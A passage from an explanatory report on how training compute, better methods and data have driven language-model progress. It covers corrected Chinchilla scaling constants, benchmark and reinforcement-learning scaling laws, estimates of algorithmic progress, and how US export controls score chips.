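The formula's published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues fitted the formula again using 240 of the training runs. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed those runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
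|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The original fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. The mistake also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed the mistake.

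With the old constants, the formula gave about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the team's other two methods also gave about 20. The corrected formula agrees with those methods, so the error didn't affect the main finding, but it did affect anyone who used the formula to plan a training run.

### What ten times the compute buys

Take a budget of 10^23 FLOP. Training compute is about 6ND, so a larger model means less text. The best split is the one where a 1 percent larger model would lower the loss by as much as 1 percent more text:

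α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

With the corrected constants, this gives a model with 29 billion parameters and 570 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.110 + 0.105 ≈ 2.03.

With 10^24 FLOP, the best model has 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.073 + 0.069 ≈ 1.96.

The same calculation for larger budgets gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
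|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.57 trillion | 2.03 | – |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.96 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 | 0.032 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by two-thirds as much. This is because the removable loss, the part above E, is proportional to C^−0.178. Every tenfold increase in compute leaves 66 percent of it, so the next increase has less to remove. Halving the removable loss takes about 49 times the compute.

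If a developer kept the number of chips and the training time fixed, and the chips became 1.41 times faster each year, as they did in large training runs after 2018, it would take 11 years to halve the removable loss. At the 1.28-fold yearly growth of FP32 vector performance, it would take 16 years. Actual training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which shortens the time to 2.4 years.

Raising compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP increases the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token only from 13.1 to 14.1 percent. But small differences in loss, such as the formula's predictions of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, can go with large differences in ability.

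#### How far the formula can be trusted

The old constants would have given losses of 1.99 and 1.90 in the example, so the predicted gain depends somewhat on the fit. It also depends on the text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), a study of 117 runs on program code, found an E of 0.22 and recommended putting much more of any extra compute into data. Ten times the compute still removes about 35 percent of the removable loss for code, almost the same as for ordinary text. However, a different formula with no floor fitted the code runs slightly better, so E is not a proven limit.

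The best test of a scaling law is a forecast made before the large run. The Marin team preregistered a forecast of the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run and was accurate to within 0.2 percent, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in the open Delphi series. Making the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run itself.

Such accuracy takes more than fitting the standard formula. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 small Delphi runs to predict the losses of seven larger ones. The Marin team's forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, while the Chinchilla formula, fitted to the small runs, was off by 0.149. The formula's error is twice the reduction in loss from the first tenfold step in the table, although the two losses were measured on different texts. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which model size and data interact. When both formulas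 were fitted to a limited subset of runs, its errors far outside the fitted range were about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. When both were fitted to the full set, they did about equally well there.

The recommended split also depends on the shapes and learning rates of the models used to fit the law. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed this in *Gemstones*, releasing more than 4,000 saved states of models that varied in both.

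### From loss to benchmark scores

Users care about whether a model can solve their problem, and loss measures this only indirectly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to predict benchmark scores directly from compute. The team, at Apple, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, it found that a simple law describes the share of correct answers, Q:

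−ln(Q) = A/C^α,

with separate constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first subtracts the score that a model would get by guessing.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(Q) on some test. A model that starts at 6 percent would then score 25, 50, 71 and 84 percent after successive increases. Progress speeds up at first and then slows, even though the law is the same throughout. This is one reason people who watch a single benchmark can easily misjudge how fast models are improving.

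Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues also note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4.

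Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 percent). On the others it was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse at some point as the loss fell. The experimental set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's models improved steadily while another group's scores rose and fell, partly because the two groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

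The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The Apple team chose popular benchmarks, trained all its models in the same way and excluded results less than 5 points above guessing, the range where sudden jumps begin. Lourie and colleagues did not select their tasks, and some of their flat trends come from models that were too similar to one another. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well, but it may not predict performance on a single task, especially one that small models can't do at all.

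Loss is a reliable proxy for ability only when comparing models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work showing that such models have about equal ability when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. If this is common, developers can't use small experiments to predict what a larger model will do.

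One explanation is the way people score the answers. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily with compute:

| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A test that accepts only perfect answers shows almost no progress for a long time and then a steep rise. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many sudden abilities are artefacts of such tests and disappear under a smoother measure. The Delphi models fit this account, since below about 10^21 FLOP they score near chance on standard benchmarks while the probability they give to the right answer rises steadily.

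But smoother measures don't remove every jump. Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain threshold, whichever measure is used.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation, which reconciles much of this. They trained the same model several times from different random starting values. On some tasks, each copy either learned the task or failed completely, and the chance of success rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size will therefore see a jump at the first size where the model succeeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same pattern in models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times, and traces the jumps to the moment when a model learns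 which earlier tokens it has to attend to for the task. All this evidence comes from small models, and training a frontier model ten times to check would be too expensive.

When small models score zero on a task, researchers can sometimes make the task easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models part of the solution as a hint, which lifts their scores above zero. One formula then describes how both compute and hints affect scores, and setting the hint to zero gives a forecast of how larger models will score without hints. The paper tests the method on hard benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition.

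### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

The scaling laws discussed so far all describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a growing amount of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on NVIDIA's GB200s, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that it had not trained on. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

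pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the paper's best method, B was about 2, so the model makes 80 percent of the possible gain with twice C_mid, 94 percent with four times and 98 percent with eight times. Returns diminish much faster than in pretraining, because the model and the set of problems stay the same.

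The curve predicted the results of longer runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the results from the next 50,000 closely matched its predictions.

The performance ceiling depended on the method. A better training objective and larger batches both raised it, while some methods that looked best early on had lower ceilings and ended up with worse results. The clearest improvement came from using a larger model. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So compute used for pretraining makes later compute more productive.

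One of the changes was a return to single precision (FP32) for the last layer's arithmetic. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disturbs training. Using FP32 reduced these differences and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Within the team's final method, it made little difference to the smaller model but still helped Scout.

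Other developers report steady gains without a visible ceiling. Microsoft AI (2026) describes log-linear improvement over thousands of training steps for its model MAI-Thinking-1, with each doubling of compute adding about the same number of points. This is compatible with an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both patterns as approximations of the same process, and finds that forecasts are more reliable for some subjects and training sets than for others.

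In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning, with the rest going to pretraining, rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Those models are far too small to establish the best split for today's largest ones. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for its pretraining.

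### Spending compute when the model is used

A trained model can use more compute on a question by reasoning for longer or by trying several times. Khatri and colleagues tested longer reasoning by raising the limit on the model's output during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model with the higher limit improved more slowly at first because each attempt took more compute, but it later overtook the model with the lower limit and had a higher performance ceiling.

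More reasoning isn't always worth the compute it uses. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta penalised its model Muse Spark during reinforcement learning for using too many reasoning tokens.

Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 5 percent chance of being right, 16 tries give a 56 percent chance of at least one right answer, and 64 tries give 96 percent. If each try has a 0.01 percent chance, even 1,024 tries give only 10 percent. The user also needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as tests that a program has to pass.

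Training compute and repeated attempts reinforce each other. On programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that −ln(Q) falls as a power of the number of tries, and falls faster for models with more training compute. When fitted to smaller models and up to 32 tries, this law predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They used it to train Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, the trained model solved more problems than the original when given one try, but fewer when given 1,024. It had become more reliable on problems the original could already solve sometimes, but no longer found some solutions that the original found only rarely.

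On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost always failed, reinforcement learning raised success with one try from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model can do in practice, at least on tasks where the model starts with very little ability. The trained model may still be using strategies that the original model would have used too rarely to appear in 1,024 tries.

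### What a fixed method leaves out

These experiments provide strong evidence that compute improves language models. Researchers varied the amount of compute directly, repeated the result on different data, and correctly predicted how future runs would perform. But they measured the effect of compute under one method at a time, while developers constantly changed their methods as compute grew.

GPT-3 and Gopher both trained on 300 billion tokens, and Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters. The corrected formula predicts that their losses would differ by less than 0.01 if they had the same training text and method. Yet Gopher scored 60.0 percent on MMLU, and GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. Better training text and other changes probably account for most of that difference.

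Later improvements reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Fortune (2026), Meta says Muse Spark's methods match the capabilities of its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also reports that models trained with similar amounts of compute differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions.

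The experiments also vary the number of operations rather than the speed of the chips. A model learns the same from 10^23 operations whether they take a week or a year, so faster chips improve it only if developers use them to perform more operations. The operations don't have to be in FP32 either, since DeepMind trained Chinchilla in BF16.

The effects of compute and methods can also depend on each other. Khatri and colleagues found that the best method at a small compute budget was not always the best at a large one. An improvement may therefore help little until developers have enough compute. Its share of the historical gain would then vary with scale, so an experiment at one scale could not fully measure it.

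## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods?

Developers have increased the training compute of their largest language models about fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same period, better methods and data have probably cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three to ten each year. If both figures are right, compute accounts for about 40 to 60 percent of the combined gain. The uncertainty is wider than this range, because the companies with the best models publish little about them and because some methods work well only with a lot of compute.

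### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3. A run of 10^25 FLOP then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the old method would have needed. When compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the share that comes from compute is

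ln(5) ÷ [ln(5) + ln(3)] = 1.61 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 59%.

Most people call the efficiency gain algorithmic progress, although it includes better training text as well as better algorithms.

### Models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known early estimate. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then fitted the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues with one change. In place of the number of parameters N, they used an effective number that grows with time:

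effective N = N × e^(a × years since the start).

Better methods can be modeled as increases in a model's effective size and effective data, meaning the number of parameters and training tokens an older model would need to perform as well. When effective size doubles, a model with 100 million parameters can perform like an older one with 200 million. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two gains multiply. For example, if effective size and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

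The central estimate was that better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that is a gain of roughly 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute contributed a little over 60 percent of the combined gain.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their formula. Some versions let the scaling exponents change over time, so that a method's value depended on the amount of compute. These versions predicted new data almost as well as the one they chose, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether better methods help large and small models equally.

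The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. The researcher Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Anson Ho reports the objection in a review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and considers it potentially devastating.

### The best models of 2022 to 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a larger role. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

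ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

Here y is a model's score on the MMLU-Pro test after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. Multiplying the compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 30 percent would score 49 percent with ten times the compute, 67 percent with a hundred times and 82 percent with a thousand times.

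The other effects can be converted into compute. Models from the last nine months of the sample had log-odds 0.69 higher than models of the first year with the same compute and a comparable developer. That is worth a factor of

10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5

in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress. All of it appears between the first and second periods, since models from late 2023 and early 2024 already had an advantage of 0.70.

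To measure progress at the frontier, they compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or 2.5 in log-odds. By their equation, compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its estimated compute would predict. Their headline finding, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, is about the level of each score rather than the rise between them. Compute explains 77 percent of the level for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

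#### Did frontier compute grow 5,000-fold?

These results rely on a 5,000-fold increase in compute between the two models. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

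The estimate for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out a little over four months later. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak would take about 19 months to complete a run that large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Llama 2 70B was also trained with far less compute than the frontier models of its time. GPT-4, released four months earlier, had used about 25 times as much. Much of the 5,000-fold increase therefore comes from comparing a medium-sized open model with a very large closed one.

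If GPT-4.5 took a more realistic 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4, compute would still account for 2.2 points of the 2.5-point gain under the equation. But ten times the compute adds only 0.47 in log-odds among the larger models of major developers, compared with 1.10 among their smaller ones. At the lower rate, compute would explain about half of the gain. This rate may be too low, because overestimating the compute of the best models makes compute look less useful.

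Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures. Without them, the best recent model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 percent, and compute accounted for 1.5 points of a gain of about 1.8. However, they seem to have counted all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those 37 billion lowers its training compute from 6 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the contribution of compute to about 0.5 points, roughly a quarter of the gain. The repeated analysis therefore supports the main result much less than it appears to.

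#### Why compute explains only 32 percent of the differences between models

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, while 47 percent is specific to individual models. Compute could still play a large role at the frontier, because the share of variation a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies within the sample, and many of these models have identical compute. Most of the data came from a leaderboard of 770 models built on only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each model its base model's compute, so compute can't explain differences in score between models built on the same base.

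Efficiency, by contrast, varies widely among models by the same developer. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. For two ordinary models, a gap that large easily outweighs a tenfold difference in compute. It matters less between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, whose compute probably differs by a factor of several hundred.

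Better methods have had their clearest effect on small models. The compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold during the period. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold.

### Methods that pay off at scale

Both studies assume that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor for a student with one GPU as for OpenAI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

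The researchers first ran ablations, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. In small transformers, most improvements since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs still left the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

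The team then looked for methods that help more as compute grows. It trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the networks commonly used for text before transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. If the removable loss is proportional to C^−a for LSTMs and C^−b for transformers, with b larger than a, then

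efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b).

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Splitting compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had, gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and all other changes give 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. With only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

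It is impossible to assign fixed shares of the progress to compute and methods when a method's value depends on the scale at which it is used. Suppose a new design is worth an 8-fold increase in compute at a small budget and a 352-fold increase at a budget a million times larger. A developer who adopts the design first and then scales up gains a factor of 8 from the design and a factor of 44 million from compute. One who scales up first gains a factor of a million from compute and a factor of 352 from the design. Both end with the same model, but on a logarithmic scale the design's share of the gain is 11 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second.

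The measured pace of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. In the team's extrapolation, mixture-of-experts transformers become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, only because compute budgets grow, while remaining twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Some of what Ho and colleagues measured as steady progress in methods may therefore have come from growing compute.

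The evidence for such large gains is still limited. The team projected them across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and nobody has tuned LSTMs at modern scale as carefully as transformers. But when the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

### How much was better data?

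Gundlach and colleagues did not test training text, which may have mattered more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and changing the model recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

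The two gains overlap, so multiplying 12 by 3.7 to get a 44-fold improvement overstates the total. Patel and Han estimate the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They also expect carefully filtered text to help large models less. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and large models need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little.

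They also argue that a compute multiplier understates the value of work on model design. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and much of the research has gone into fixing these problems. An attribution study will count the resulting larger run as growth in compute, even though the run would have failed without the new methods.

Beren Millidge also gives data most of the credit in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge argues that even the success of reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because pretraining had to make models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

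Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes it even harder to separate gains from methods and gains from compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger BERT's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. This is a 30-fold efficiency gain only if we ignore the compute used to train BERT.

This affects the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found among small models. Their comparison ends with Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. NVIDIA had already trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the model at the start of the comparison used.

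### Estimates from many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks quickly become too easy to track progress over several years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

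A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so the team could relate ability to both afterwards:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + quality of methods.

To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of one generation share their methods and data but differ in size, so differences in ability should reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, the quality term rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

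e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. Across the three generations, the 95 percent intervals run from 1 to 50, and each estimate of k comes from only four models.

The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. With the average k of 0.168, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(5) ≈ 0.27 units, about half of that yearly rise.

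The next table compares the estimates. The last column assumes training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess and includes training after pretraining.

| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | Range | Share of growth due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | – | 68% |
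| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5-fold | – | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 47% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 41% |

The range for the 2024 study is wider than originally published because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data. The narrow range in the first row covers only one standard deviation and leaves out most of the uncertainty about how well each recipe was tuned.

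Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. By these estimates, they would directly explain roughly 10 to 20 percent of the growth in effective compute.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Compute and methods have improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. If compute grew fivefold, efficiency grew threefold, and every model lay exactly on the trend, the data would fit any other efficiency gain equally well, as long as the assumed effect of compute changed to match. Only models off the trend can separate the two, such as a small new model that matches a large old one. Comparing models of one generation, as the 2025 study did, avoids this problem but leaves little data.

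Finding better methods also takes compute. Many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones, so developers have to test them at scale. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that compute for experiments may limit the pace of research. If so, some of the progress attributed to methods would have been impossible without more or faster chips, but no study has measured how much. Tadepalli also finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the biggest uncertainty in forecasting whether AI could speed up its own development, since existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

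Most of these studies also largely leave out reasoning models. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues' analysis only cover the period up to 2023, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute those models used while answering. With those models included, the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress was smaller, though still larger than that of any other factor.

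### Reasoning models as a test

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score among models without reasoning rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Epoch AI's scores for the Llama 3.1 models allow a rough estimate of what compute contributed. Meta trained the versions with 8 and 405 billion parameters on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took 51 times as much compute. The larger model scores 129.0 and the smaller one 115.4, which works out to 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 5.6 points for a fivefold increase.

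Compute growing fivefold a year could therefore explain nearly all of the 6 points gained each year before reasoning models, but only about 40 percent of the 14 points gained each year since. This estimate is crude because the smaller model's score could be anywhere from 104 to 121. Judging by the Llama 2 models, a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. At that rate, compute alone would have added more than 6 points a year.

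DeepSeek's models offer a more direct comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month later. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7. At 8 points per tenfold increase in training compute, gaining the extra 6.6 points through compute alone would have taken almost seven times as much. Epoch AI cites a similar estimate for early reasoning models, about tenfold.

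Training compute alone does not easily explain the acceleration. There is no sign that it began to grow faster in 2024, and according to Epoch AI's review, models improved over the following year without much growth in training compute. But R1 also uses far more compute per answer than V3, so some of its gain comes from compute used after training. Reasoning training would also have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes.

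The role of reasoning is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that separate trends for models with and without reasoning best fit three of four measures of ability. But reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and extra compute per answer all spread within the same few months, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Those three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration.

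Reasoning models also do not fully explain the timing of the acceleration. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found that capability growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. A LessWrong discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, points out that several models without reasoning already lie on the faster trend. Something else, perhaps better data, may have started the acceleration.

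### The case against compute as the main cause

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has made the best-known case against relying on scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asks whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

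Hooker's main evidence is that small models now regularly outperform much larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises two of the examples: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. Hooker finds the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. If an 8-billion-parameter model can replace one 20 times its size within a year or two, a developer who spends heavily on scale gains only a short lead. Hooker argues that scaling laws offer limited reassurance because they reliably predict pretraining loss but not what a model will be able to do.

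Estimates of the compute needed to catch up with earlier models support this. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell about 44-fold a year in one version of its calculation. That is several times faster than most estimates in the table. The improvement from V3 to R1 also fits Hooker's argument, because it came from a change in training method.

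Comparing parameters exaggerates the gain in efficiency, though, because developers now train small models on much more text. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. Falcon therefore used about five times as much training compute, although it has 22 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B matched it seven months later with about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large gain, but similar in size to the faster estimates in the table.

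Small new models can beat large old ones even though scale still helps. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scores 116.3 on the ECI, compared with 111.7 for the older Falcon 180B, but the 70-billion-parameter version, trained with the same methods, scores 122.6.

The relationship between compute and the best achievable performance may also be steadier than Hooker suggests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Limits estimated from older models held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2 percent. But in mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit with the same amount of compute.

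## What happens to developers that cannot get the newest chips?

Since October 2022, US export controls have kept NVIDIA's fastest chips from Chinese companies. This created a rough natural experiment, because capable developers lost access to the best hardware for political reasons unrelated to their training methods. If compute drives progress, this loss should have set them back. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average since 2023.

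### How officials score a chip

US officials rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). For floating-point formats, the definition that Del Sozzo and colleagues give comes to

TPP = peak TFLOP/s × bits per number.

A chip's score is the highest it achieves in any number format, measured without sparsity. The H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8, so its score is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Its FP32 vector performance would give a score of only 67 × 32 ≈ 2,100.

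| NVIDIA GPU | TPP | Score from FP32 vector performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 620 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | 2,100 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 2,600 |
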